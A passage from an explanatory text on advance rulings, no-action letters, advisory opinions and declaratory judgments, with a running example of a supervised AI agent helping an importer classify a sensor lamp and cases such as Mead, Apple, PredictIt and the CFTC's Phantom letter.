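A customs ruling doesn't bind a court, as *United States v. Mead* (2001) shows. Mead imported day planners, and for several years customs let them in duty-free. It then reclassified them as bound diaries, which carried a duty of 4 per cent. The Supreme Court held that the ruling lacked the force of law, partly because 46 customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 such rulings a year. It said judges should give a ruling only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The appeals court then reconsidered the case and again decided that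 the planners were not diaries.

### The sensor lamp goes to customs

Suppose the importer is in the United States, but the invented duty rates still apply. The manager agreed to store the lamps for about three days while customs answered. When the agent reads the ruling procedure, it learns that an answer usually takes up to 30 days, but the customer will cancel after three weeks. It also learns that customs issues these rulings for goods that have not yet arrived, and the first consignment is already at the port.

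The agent should not solve this by itself, because the manager approved a different plan. It reports both facts to her and adds that, under US law, an importer can generally protest a classification within 180 days after customs makes its final assessment of the duty, and so recover an overpayment. This makes the problem easier and corrects the statement in the earlier request that overpaid duty was lost.

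The manager decides to file the first consignment under the lamp heading, pay the $12,000, and ask for a ruling to cover the remaining four consignments. The agent drafts the application, which describes the lamp and its main use, lists the materials and values of the components, and includes photographs, the manual and the manufacturer's statement about the sensor. The agent copies the case for each heading and the closest published ruling from its earlier request to the manager. She checks the facts and submits the application.

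On the twenty-sixth day, customs replies that the device is a measuring instrument. The importer can now cite the ruling to protest the duty on the first consignment, and can bring in the other four duty-free. The agent cites the ruling in each declaration and compares every new shipment with the ruling's description, because customs applies a classification ruling only to identical goods. If the manufacturer changes the sensor so that it works only while the lamp is on, the importer has to request a new ruling.

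If customs had chosen the lamp heading, the importer would have paid duty on all five consignments or challenged the ruling. Either way, the importer would no longer risk a penalty for wrongly declaring the later consignments. Customs might later reverse the ruling, but once a ruling has been in effect for 60 days, US law requires the agency to publish the proposed reversal, invite comments, and wait 60 days after its final decision before applying it.

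### Rulings for a class or a product

The importer's ruling covers only that importer's transactions. Australia offers two kinds of tax ruling that cover many people at once. A class ruling applies to everyone in a defined group who takes part in the same scheme, such as employees who receive shares under one company's plan. The employer applies once, and the tax office publishes a ruling that every eligible employee can rely on. A product ruling covers people who invest in the same product. The promoter applies before selling the investment, and the ruling protects investors as long as the promoter carries out the scheme as described.

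These rulings save many people from asking the same question, and someone with few resources gets the same protection as a wealthy investor with a tax lawyer. But one applicant supplies the facts for everybody, so if the promoter departs from the description, the investors can lose their protection without having done anything wrong.

People may also read too much into a ruling. Australia's tax office introduced product rulings in the late 1990s, after it had denied deductions to thousands of investors in mass-marketed schemes. The office states in these rulings that it does not endorse the investment commercially. Even so, some investors in the forestry companies Timbercorp and Great Southern, which collapsed in 2009, had taken a product ruling as a sign that the business was sound. An agent that reports a product ruling to its principal should make clear that the ruling concerns tax treatment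 and is not evidence that the product is a good buy.

### Why few taxpayers ask

Givati found that few taxpayers sought advance rulings, despite the value of certainty. The IRS issued 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981 and only 1,436 in 2007. In 2007, taxpayers also filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. Givati argued that taxpayers avoid asking for rulings because doing so usually puts them at a strategic disadvantage. He did not think the fee explained the low numbers, since there were few rulings even when the IRS charged nothing.

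In his account, the taxpayer plans a transaction on which the law supports either a low tax or a high one. It can request a ruling first or go ahead and declare the low tax. A request raises the chance that the IRS inspects the transaction from about 1 per cent, the IRS's audit rate for individuals at the time, to 100 per cent. Large companies gain less from silence because the IRS audits many of them every year. But auditors still miss some doubtful items in a long return, and a request for a ruling identifies one for the IRS.

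A taxpayer may be safer leaving an issue to a local examiner than requesting a ruling from the specialists in Washington, even if auditors are sure to find it. A less expert examiner makes more mistakes both for and against the taxpayer, who can appeal the harmful ones and keep quiet about the rest. The IRS may also be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, where concessions stay private, because it publishes rulings and other taxpayers will demand the same treatment.

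Givati's final argument against requesting an advance ruling concerns commitment. In his example, a transaction would earn $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000. The taxpayer could instead make a deal that yields $40,000 after tax.

If the taxpayer asks for a ruling and the IRS insists on $80,000, the taxpayer switches to the other deal, because going ahead and then litigating would yield only $32,000 on average. A taxpayer that has already gone ahead can no longer switch, and would rather litigate for an expected $32,000 than pay the $80,000 and keep $20,000. The IRS knows this, so if the facts are unusually favourable to the taxpayer, it may accept the lower tax rather than risk a court precedent that would reduce its revenue from other taxpayers.

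Givati acknowledges some benefits to requesting a ruling. A ruling removes the risk of a penalty, though he thinks that risk is small for a taxpayer with a reasonable legal position. The request can also work as a threat, since the IRS may prefer collecting a moderate tax on the proposed transaction to collecting less on whatever the taxpayer would do instead. He concludes that the disadvantages usually outweigh these benefits.

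His figures show how much the choice depends on the odds of inspection. Suppose the IRS never backs down and would rule favourably one time in five, as a court would. Asking for a ruling is then worth $48,000 on average before the fee (a fifth of $80,000 plus four fifths of $40,000). Going ahead without asking is worth $79,520 if the chance of inspection is 1 per cent, and it remains the better choice until that chance reaches two thirds. An agent that leaves the odds of inspection out of its forecast, as an earlier section recommended, would compare $48,000 with the $40,000 from the other deal. It would advise asking if the ruling cost less than $8,000, so at the 2007 fee of $10,000 it would advise taking the other deal.

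The evidence for Givati's account is indirect. He shows that rulings were rare and that taxpayers had reasons not to want them, but he did not observe taxpayers deciding whether to request one. Court cases are also an imperfect comparison, because many depend on disputed facts that no ruling could have settled. His argument about penalties applies poorly to the lamp example, where the penalty is large.

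### When rulings raise investment or compliance

Later models show more benefit from asking. De Simone, Sansing and Seidman (2013), in *When Are Enhanced Relationship Tax Compliance Programs Mutually Beneficial?*, analysed programmes in which a company discloses its doubtful tax positions in return for an early answer. They found that both sides can gain even if their interests conflict, because they waste less money on disputes when the company claims fewer weakly supported positions and the authority challenges fewer strong ones.

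*Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2017) models an investor deciding whether to buy a ruling. A ruling can encourage investment that uncertainty would have deterred, but the investor will pay only up to a certain fee. An authority that wants to maximise revenue may charge more than that, unless rulings also save it audit costs or help it find doubtful issues. Givati's figures include a simple case of a ruling encouraging a transaction. If inspection is certain and the IRS will litigate, the taxpayer never attempts the original transaction without a ruling, but goes ahead one time in five with a free one.

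Data on real companies support parts of both accounts. *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits* (Beck and Lisowsky, 2014) uses confidential IRS records on a programme in which large companies settle issues with the agency before filing. Companies with moderate reserves for uncertain tax positions were more likely to join than those with small or large reserves. This suggests that companies with little doubt have no need to ask, and that those with the most to lose prefer not to raise the issue. The programme covers a whole return, though, so it is only a rough guide to requests about a single transaction.

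Givati also predicted little growth in advance pricing agreements, in which a multinational company and a tax authority agree on how to price dealings between the company's subsidiaries. The IRS completed about 80 in 2007. It completed 156 in 2023, 142 in 2024 and 110 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). The number fell recently because staff shrank from 126 people to 108 in a year, while demand has risen. Companies have an extra reason to want these agreements, because without them two countries can tax the same profit.

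Ordinary letter rulings are still scarce. *Winning by Losing* (2025), a study of unfavourable rulings, puts the number at hundreds a year. The IRS estimates that 3,956 people and organisations a year use its ruling procedure, but that figure includes requests for determination letters. By comparison, the IRS's lawyers closed 20,313 Tax Court cases in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Chief Counsel* statistics.

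The contrast with customs suggests that price and speed matter more than Givati allowed. Customs inspects only a small share of shipments, so importers also have a reason not to request a ruling, yet they were obtaining thousands of free rulings a year when the Supreme Court decided *Mead*. But an importer that ships the same product every month gets more use from a ruling, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

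### Rulings as private favours

The threat that Givati described is stronger when the taxpayer's alternative is another country. A multinational can offer to locate its profits wherever it gets the best terms, and a small country may accept a low tax on profits it would otherwise not tax at all. The countries where the company would have paid more lose revenue and have no part in the discussion.

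In November 2014, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of leaked Luxembourg tax rulings, known as LuxLeaks. The accounting firm PwC had obtained them for more than 300 companies between 2002 and 2010. Many of the rulings approved structures that moved profits through Luxembourg at very low tax rates. Luxembourg's government replied that the rulings complied with its law, and they probably protected the companies against its own tax office. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees who had leaked documents. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held that convicting one of them, Raphaël Halet, had violated his freedom of expression.

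The Apple case tested whether a ruling could protect a company from anyone other than the authority that issued it. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland's tax authority approved a method for calculating the taxable profits of the Irish branches of two Apple companies. The companies attributed most of their profits to head offices outside Ireland. The European Commission found that these head offices had no employees or premises, and decided in 2016 that the rulings gave Apple illegal state aid, a selective advantage that EU governments may not grant. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland and Apple challenged the decision.

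The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision in 2020 because the Commission had not proved that Apple received an advantage. On 10 September 2024, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and upheld the decision, so Apple had to pay. The Irish authority had never revoked its rulings, but they gave Apple no defence because a different institution, the Commission, was applying a different body of law.

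The Court did not condemn tax rulings in general. In 2022 and 2023, the Commission lost its cases over rulings that Luxembourg gave Fiat, Amazon and Engie. In the Fiat case, the Court held that the Commission had measured the ruling against its own standard instead of Luxembourg's tax law. A ruling that correctly applies a country's ordinary rules gives the applicant certainty without giving it a lower tax than others in the same position.

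The best defence of advance rulings is that they let companies learn the tax consequences of a deal before they commit to it. *Tax Certainty?*, a working paper on Uganda's private rulings, points out that these consequences can be costly if a company structures a merger or cross-border deal badly. Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse, asks whether publishing rulings would be enough to control the risks, or whether countries should abolish them. Abolishing them would leave honest applicants without an answer, and a company and an official could still reach a private understanding during an audit, where it would be even harder to see.

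### What publication and exchange changed

The United States dealt with secrecy much earlier. Until the 1970s, the IRS shared private letter rulings only with the people who had asked for them. It then lost two freedom of information cases, and Congress set rules for disclosure. The IRS has published the rulings since 1977. It doesn't publish advance pricing agreements, which Congress made confidential in 1999.

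Europe responded to LuxLeaks mainly by having EU tax authorities automatically exchange information about cross-border rulings and advance pricing agreements, which they have done since 2017. An OECD standard extends similar exchanges to countries outside the EU. Because of this standard, a company that asks the IRS for a ruling on a deal with a related party abroad must say whether the ruling could fall into any of five categories, such as transfer pricing or a reduction in taxable profit that the company's accounts don't show.

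When tax authorities exchange rulings, a foreign authority can challenge an arrangement that costs it revenue, but competitors do not see the terms the company received. Publication reveals those terms to competitors and lets outsiders check whether the authority treats similar taxpayers alike. Both practices make rulings less attractive to applicants who want confidentiality. *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’*, in International Tax Review, reports that tax directors have been avoiding rulings as disclosure rules have expanded, and looking for certainty elsewhere. Some of those directors may have wanted only to keep a commercial plan private.

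Published rulings also overrepresent favourable answers. From 2002 to 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year, excluding technical ones about accounting methods, and published an average of 1,332 rulings. Givati reports that taxpayers withdrew the other 320. Applicants usually withdraw when they learn that the answer will be unfavourable, so an agent that searches the published letters will find most of the cases in which the IRS agreed but miss many in which it was about to refuse.

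## No-action letters and advisory opinions from regulators

The importer learned from its customs ruling which heading customs would apply. Many regulators give a narrower answer, telling the applicant only whether their staff would press for enforcement and leaving the legal question open. The best-known answers of this kind come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale and trading of shares, bonds and similar investments.

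### Asking the SEC's staff

When a company cannot tell whether it must register a planned share offer of an unusual kind with the SEC before making it, its lawyers first check whether the SEC's staff will answer the question. As with tax rulings, some of the most uncertain questions do not qualify. The SEC's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980) listed subjects on which the staff would express no view. They included hypothetical questions and factual ones that the staff could not check, such as who controls a company. The list also covered novel property investments, because people might draw the wrong conclusions from a letter while the law was still developing.

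Morley and Osheroff (1984) noted in *Procedures for Responding to Requests for Interpretive and No-Action Letters*, a memo to the SEC's lawyers, that the staff would not write a letter about a transaction that had already taken place.

The company's lawyers then write the request. Under the instructions in the SEC's *Corporation Finance Submission Form for No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters*, they must name everyone involved and include every fact needed to reach a conclusion. They must also explain why they think there is a problem, and give their own opinion and its basis. They should address only the situation at hand, not every variation that might arise later.

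Morley and Osheroff describe how the SEC then handled the request. A staff lawyer researched the legal question and the company, looking for earlier letters, shareholder complaints and any interest from the enforcement division. If facts were missing, the lawyer phoned the applicant and asked for a supplementary letter. If the enforcement division was investigating somebody in the deal, the lawyer found out whether a favourable answer would harm its case. The lawyer then sent the chief counsel's office a draft reply, with a memo pointing out anything that weighed against the conclusion. The details may have changed since 1984, but Givati's warning that a request attracts attention clearly applies here.

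The staff's reply is often a few lines long. In 1980, the staff stopped restating the facts and began attaching their answer to the incoming letter, so readers need both documents. The staff may reply that they will not recommend enforcement, that they cannot give that assurance, or that they will express no view. No rule sets a deadline for the reply.

Both letters then become public. The regulation *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, in the eCFR, lets the company ask for a delay of up to 120 days, which might give it time to announce the deal. If the staff refuse the delay, the company has 30 days to withdraw its letter. If it does, it receives no answer, and the letter stays in the SEC's files unpublished.

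### What the letter promises

In a favourable letter, the staff of one SEC division promise not to recommend enforcement to the commissioners if the company does what it described. Morley and Osheroff reproduce the paragraph that closed most of these letters. In it, the staff warn that different facts might require a different conclusion, and say they are stating only their position on enforcement and do not "purport to express any legal conclusion". In an interpretive letter, the staff do explain what a rule means in the applicant's situation, but this is still only their view.

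The promise leaves several people free to act against the company:

- The commissioners can bring a case anyway. Under the SEC's *Informal and Other Procedures*, staff opinions are not an official expression of the commission's views. But enforcement cases normally start with a staff recommendation, so the risk is small while the staff keep to their position.
- The staff can change their position. In *No-Action Letters*, its guide for investors, the SEC reserves their right to do so.
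- Private plaintiffs can sue, and a court can disagree with the staff.

A no-action letter does not bind the courts. Some Wal-Mart shareholders wanted a shareholder vote on a proposal that the company report on its equal-employment record. The SEC's staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action if Wal-Mart left the proposal off the ballot. The shareholders sued, and in 1993 a federal judge in New York ordered the company to include it.

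If customs officials had sent the importer a no-action letter instead of a ruling, they would have promised only not to seek a penalty for declaring the lamp as an instrument. The importer still would not know which heading was correct, and customs could still bill it for the duty.

The letter also protects only the company that asked, unless the staff allow others to rely on it. According to the SEC's guide, the staff sometimes allow this for people whose facts are substantially similar. An agent that finds a letter addressed to somebody else therefore has to check for that permission before relying on the letter.

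### When lawyers and courts treat letters as law

These letters have far more influence than their closing paragraph suggests. The SEC's corporate finance division was writing more than a thousand a year by 1980. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had earlier praised the process as "an outstanding example of administrative accessibility and pragmatism". Securities lawyers follow letters sent to other people's clients, and even a staff manual of answers given by telephone. They do so largely because nothing else covers the finer points of the rules, according to Truth on the Market's *Legal Status of the SEC's Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2006).

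A market can come to depend on no-action letters. When a company offers to buy back its bonds, SEC rules normally require it to keep the offer open for 20 business days, but staff letters have allowed shorter periods for some offers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Honored in the Breach* (2013) reports that these letters had set the "de facto standards" for such deals, though they lacked the force of law. Companies were also combining approved features in ways the staff had never formally considered.

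In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, Nagy (1998) found that many judges accepted the letters as definitive readings of securities law without analysing the disputed provision themselves. She argued that this automatic deference had no basis in legal doctrine and proposed a framework for examining a letter before relying on it.

The letters arguably deserve some weight, because the staff who write them work with the same provisions every day. But the staff hear only the applicant's account of the facts, and no opposing lawyer tests it. They may also decide not to pursue conduct that they think is illegal but harmless. A judge who treats such leniency as an interpretation of the statute is making a mistake, and an AI agent searching for legal authority could easily make it too.

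In a 2019 speech, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *SECret Garden*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce worried that staff guidance had become a body of "secret law" that binds companies in practice without review by the courts or the commissioners. *Suing the SEC* (2026) likewise attributes much of the agency's power to informal rules and to its habit of attaching conditions to leniency. A company that needs the staff's letter will usually accept the conditions, even if the SEC could not have imposed them by rule.

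The traditional reply is that the letters impose nothing for a court to review. In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. SEC* (1995), the Second Circuit considered a letter that let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel leave a proposal against employment discrimination off its ballot. The pension fund behind the proposal argued that the SEC had changed its policy without public consultation. The court held that no-action letters do not determine anyone's legal position, so the SEC did not have to consult. It also held that the fund could not sue the SEC, because the fund could sue Cracker Barrel instead.

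In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a different view in a case about PredictIt, a website on which people bet small sums on political events. PredictIt had operated since 2014 under a no-action letter from staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. In 2022, the staff withdrew the letter and told the site to close. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* explains that the court treated the letter as equivalent to a licence, because it let PredictIt operate and CFTC rules allow recipients to rely on such letters. The court concluded that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary. Carlton Fields' *Fifth Circuit Breaks From No-Action Pack* notes that a concurring opinion acknowledged a conflict with three other appeals courts.

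*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, in the Michigan Law Review, defends the older view. It argues that a no-action letter falls short of a promise never to enforce, and treats the letter as an exercise of prosecutorial discretion. If regulators must justify withdrawing a letter, the recipient can invest with more confidence, but staff may write fewer letters because each one is harder to undo. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* expected some hesitation of this kind.

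The Fifth Circuit does not hear every challenge to a no-action letter. In an unpublished decision, it dismissed an advocacy group's case about advice that SEC staff had given a company, for lack of jurisdiction (Fifth Circuit, 2024).

### The Phantom letter

A CFTC letter from March 2026 shows how much staff can demand in return for a promise not to recommend enforcement. Phantom Technologies makes a self-custodial wallet, software that lets people hold crypto assets without handing them to a company. Phantom wanted to let its users trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an asset's price or an election result. The trades would take place on exchanges the CFTC already regulates, and Phantom would earn a fee.

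The question was whether this would make Phantom an introducing broker, which is paid for soliciting or accepting derivatives orders and has to register. Jenner & Block's *CFTC No-Action Letter For Self-Custodial Crypto Wallet Reflects Shift In Regulatory Approach* (2026) explains that the CFTC has read "soliciting or accepting" broadly. In the 2000s, CFTC staff letters excused some companies with passive trading software from registration, but only if the user already had a relationship with the broker and the company charged no fee on each trade. Phantom planned to introduce users to brokers and charge per-trade fees, so the earlier letters did not cover it.

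The CFTC's Market Participants Division replied on 17 March that it would not recommend enforcement if Phantom met certain conditions. Jenner & Block attributes the letter to the Division of Enforcement, but the CFTC's announcement, reproduced by Mondo Visione as *CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Position To Self-Custodial Crypto Asset Wallet Software Provider* (2026), names the Market Participants Division. The difference matters because under a CFTC rule a no-action letter binds only the division that issues it, not the commission or its other staff.

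Phantom must stay passive. It may not hold users' assets, generate signals to buy or sell, or choose how to route an order. Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026), in *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets*, set out the other conditions, which include these:

- Phantom must disclose its fees, its conflicts of interest and the risks of trading, and users must acknowledge the disclosures.
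- Users must be able to reach the exchange or broker without going through Phantom.
- Phantom must follow the marketing rules that apply to registered brokers.
- It must keep records that prove it complies, and tell the division if it becomes insolvent.
- It must accept the CFTC's power to investigate it and bring enforcement cases against it.

Phantom and every exchange or broker it works with must also agree to be jointly and severally liable for Phantom's violations of derivatives law, which means a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Phantom Technologies Inc* (2026) adds that Phantom must file the agreement with the CFTC. The shared liability gives an exchange a strong reason to examine Phantom's software before connecting to it, and it gives the CFTC a registered company to pursue if Phantom cannot pay.

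Jenner & Block describes the result as a bargain in which Phantom behaves much as if it were registered and the CFTC doesn't insist that it register. CFTC staff did not conclude that Phantom's plan falls outside the registration requirement. Their promise lasts only until the CFTC issues a rule or guidance on how that requirement applies to software providers.

At first, only Phantom could use the letter, and Valdez and colleagues advised similar companies to request their own. On 17 September 2026, the same division extended the relief to all providers of passive trading software, including those outside the crypto business. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Extends No-Action Relief For Introducing Broker Registration*, a provider has to meet ten conditions, including joint liability, and file the required notices.

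The rule that was supposed to replace the Phantom letter has not appeared. The Block's *Regulators keep moving on crypto* (2026) reports that the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, alluded to such a rule in May. It also quotes an industry source who warned that a future commission could undo the relief, though doing so would become harder as more companies used it. The relief also does not settle questions under other laws. Wallet developers whose users trade securities have to look to the SEC, whose staff issued a separate statement in April with its own conditions, as Fenwick's *Wallet to Wall Street* describes.

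In six months, terms that one company had accepted became the working rules for an industry, without the public consultation that a formal rule normally requires. Critics have objected to this practice at the CFTC for years. Peirce (2014) argued in *Regulating through the Back Door at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, written before she joined the SEC, that the agency used staff letters and similar methods to impose binding obligations. Risk.net's *Commissioners attack CFTC's no-action letters* reports that the CFTC had issued more than 200 letters or other guidance on 36 rules made after the 2008 financial crisis. One former commissioner complained that commissioners saw many of them only the night before. In Euromoney's *No-action action*, Commissioner Summer Mersinger objects to granting the same relief repeatedly when the agency could fix the rule.

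Letters do save time, and the Phantom letter allowed the staff to see a real product before drafting a rule for all such products. But the objection grows stronger the longer the CFTC leaves the temporary terms in place.

### A channel that closed

A regulator that answers questions voluntarily can stop doing so. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a company must hold a vote at its annual meeting on any qualifying shareholder proposal, such as a call to report on its carbon emissions, but it may exclude proposals on certain grounds. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal usually sent the SEC's staff a no-action request, asking them to agree first.

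On 17 November 2025, the staff said they would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026. They cited a long government shutdown, a large backlog of filings that needed prompt attention, and the extensive guidance already available, as quoted in *Shareholder Proposals (2025)*. They made an exception for the claim that a proposal was not a proper subject for shareholders under state law.

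A company could still obtain a letter on the other grounds if it or its lawyers declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff would then reply that they did not object, relying solely on that declaration. The company could show the letter to its shareholders, but the staff had not independently assessed whether the exclusion was justified.

In the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), published on 14 August, the staff stopped answering these requests altogether, with immediate effect and until further notice. They also withdrew the letters based on a company's declaration and disclosed that nobody had submitted a request under the November exception. Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, but a shareholder who thinks the exclusion is illegal now has to persuade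 the company or sue it.

The SEC still accepts no-action requests on other subjects. But in its statement, the SEC repeated its 1976 position that neither the commission nor its staff has to respond to companies' notices about shareholder proposals. An organisation that programs its agent to send a certain kind of question to a regulator should have the agent check whether the regulator still answers such questions, and give it somebody else to ask if not.

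### Opinions with a deadline or legal force

Congress can require an agency to issue advisory opinions. US law makes it a crime to pay someone for referring patients for treatment that a federal health programme covers. The offence is broad enough that it could cover ordinary discounts and free services, so in 1996 Congress required the health department to issue advisory opinions on proposed or existing arrangements. The department's inspector general writes the opinions.

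The inspector general has ten working days after receiving a request to accept it, decline it or ask for more information. After formally accepting it, the office has 60 days to issue an opinion, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. The applicant pays for the staff's time. The opinion binds the department and the applicant, but nobody else can rely on it. The inspector general may later rescind an opinion, but does not penalise an applicant who disclosed the facts fully, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stopped when told to.

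Even these opinions often do not declare an arrangement lawful. The inspector general frequently concludes that the arrangement could violate the law if the parties had the wrong intent, but that the risk of abuse is low enough for the office not to impose sanctions. Such an opinion is in effect a no-action letter. It binds the inspector general's own department but not the Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal violations and is consulted before the opinion is issued.

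Under the same statute, nobody may use a person's failure to request an opinion as evidence of an intent to break the law. But people who do ask can receive an unfavorable opinion. In 2020, the inspector general refused to approve Pfizer's plan to help Medicare patients pay their share of the cost of a heart drug priced at about $225,000 a year. Pfizer sued, and a federal appeals court sided with the government in 2022.

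The Justice Department offers a weaker assurance in competition law. A company planning a joint venture with a rival, for example, can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The division describes its present enforcement intentions but can still sue later if it thinks the public interest requires a suit. According to its regulation, it has never brought a criminal case after a favourable letter when the applicant had made full and true disclosure. The division has no general deadline for replying, though in 2020, during the pandemic, it promised to answer some urgent health-related requests within seven days.

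The division can also revise its earlier statements. In 2015, it gave the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, a favourable letter about new rules for licensing patents. Five years later, under different leadership, it published a supplement that criticised how others had used the letter and how the IEEE's rules had worked.

The Justice Department issues opinions on questions about bribing foreign officials. Unusually, if the department approves the conduct in question, a court later presumes it was lawful unless the government proves otherwise.

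| Channel | Time to answer | Effect of a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letter | No deadline | Staff will not recommend enforcement; commissioners, courts and private plaintiffs remain free to act |
| Health inspector general's advisory opinion | 60 days from acceptance, with pauses | Binds the health department and the applicant |
| Antitrust business review letter | No general deadline | States the division's present intentions; it may still sue |
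| Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery | 30 days from a complete request | Creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful |

### Reliance as a defence

A person who followed an official answer may have a defence even if the answer was wrong. The leading American case is *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The company had discharged industrial waste into a river without a permit, and the government prosecuted it under an 1899 statute. The company argued that the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long interpreted it as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The trial judge refused to hear evidence of that interpretation.

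The Supreme Court held that the statute did cover the discharge, but that the government could not fairly punish a company that the responsible agency had misled about the law. The company was therefore entitled to show that it had reasonably relied on the agency's interpretation.

Section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, contains a similar defence. It protects a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves invalid or wrong. The statement must appear in one of these:

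- a statute or other enactment
- a court's decision, opinion or judgment
- an administrative order or grant of permission
- an official interpretation by the officer or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question.

The defendant has to prove the defence. An SEC no-action letter doesn't fit the list well, because the staff disclaim any legal conclusion in it. An interpretive letter fits better, but a court would still have to decide whether the staff's view counts as the agency's. Federal securities law protects people who in good faith follow an SEC rule, regulation or order, but a staff letter is none of these.

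The defence is also much stronger against punishment than in a dispute about money. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked his former employer how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on its outdated answer, took extra work, and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them because bad advice from an official cannot authorise spending that Congress has not approved.

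The Model Penal Code's list does not include private lawyers, and their advice does not usually excuse a crime. Otherwise, a client could obtain immunity by finding a lawyer willing to give the desired answer. The advice can still help when the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal or meant to break the law. The client normally has to show that they gave the lawyer every material fact before acting, and then followed the advice in good faith. A client who uses this defence also generally gives up confidentiality for related conversations with the lawyer.

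A lawyer's advice protects more against civil penalties that depend on carelessness. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an executor whose tax return was late because he had left it to his lawyer. But it said that a taxpayer who follows a lawyer's advice on a question of tax law, such as whether any tax is due, ordinarily acts reasonably.

For the lamp, a good opinion from a customs lawyer might persuade officials that the importer took reasonable care and should not pay the $24,000 penalty, but the importer would still owe the $12,000 in duty. The importer would also need to show what its lawyer knew, so the agent should save the exact facts and questions it sent. If the agent consulted only an AI adviser, like the automated Counselor that O'Keefe imagined, the importer could show that it made an effort, but it could not assume that a court would treat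 the advice as a lawyer's.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Until 2024, *Chevron* (1984) required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

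The majority's reasoning comes close to Dworkin's view that hard legal questions have right answers. The majority said that even a very obscure statute has "a single, best meaning", which courts must find using the ordinary tools of interpretation. An agency's view can still persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it since. Where Congress has given the agency discretion, such as the power to define a term, the court checks that the agency has stayed within it.

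*Loper Bright* changes little about a no-action letter's basic promise, because regulators can still choose which cases to bring. Informal staff letters had already rarely qualified for *Chevron* deference since *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001). *Loper Bright* also concerned statutes and left in place a separate doctrine, narrowed in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), under which courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulations.

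The larger effect is on the formal rules that companies hope will replace the letters. Before 2024, a rule based on a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute was fairly safe in court. Now a challenger can defeat it by showing that another interpretation is better. An AI agent forecasting a court's ruling should therefore give the agency's interpretation less weight than older cases suggest, particularly if that interpretation has changed. But it should not discard those cases, because the Supreme Court said earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

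Phantom's position shows why the source of an agency's power matters. If a customer sued Phantom for operating without registration, the court would decide whether the company solicits or accepts orders. The staff's letter would carry little weight because the staff did not answer that question in it. A formal CFTC rule would protect Phantom much better, since Congress has expressly allowed the agency to exclude people from the definition of an introducing broker by rule.

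## Declaratory judgments and test cases

A court might not rule on Phantom's registration until a customer sued, perhaps after the company had run the business for years. A declaratory judgment can provide such a ruling earlier, because it states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or act.

US federal courts have been able to issue declaratory judgments since the Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934, which gives a declaration the force of a final judgment. The losing side can appeal, but otherwise the two sides cannot relitigate the same question. If the loser ignores the declaration, the winner can ask the court for an order enforcing it.

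Asking a court is also riskier than asking the IRS, which warns applicants before issuing an unfavourable ruling and lets them withdraw. A company that sues usually needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission to drop the case once the other side has answered.

### A dispute with an opponent

The US Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the 1934 Act likewise requires an actual controversy. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in a dispute between the insurer Aetna and Edwin Haworth, who had five life insurance policies. Haworth stopped paying premiums on four of them in 1930 and 1931, and on the fifth in 1934. Each time, he claimed that he was totally and permanently disabled, which would have excused him from paying under the policies. Aetna replied that he was not disabled and that the policies had lapsed.

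Haworth kept renewing his claims, with doctors' certificates, but never sued. Aetna had to hold more than $20,000 in reserve for policies that it thought were worth $45 in total, and its witnesses might die or disappear before he went to court. Aetna asked a federal court to declare that four policies had lapsed and that it owed only $45 on the fifth.

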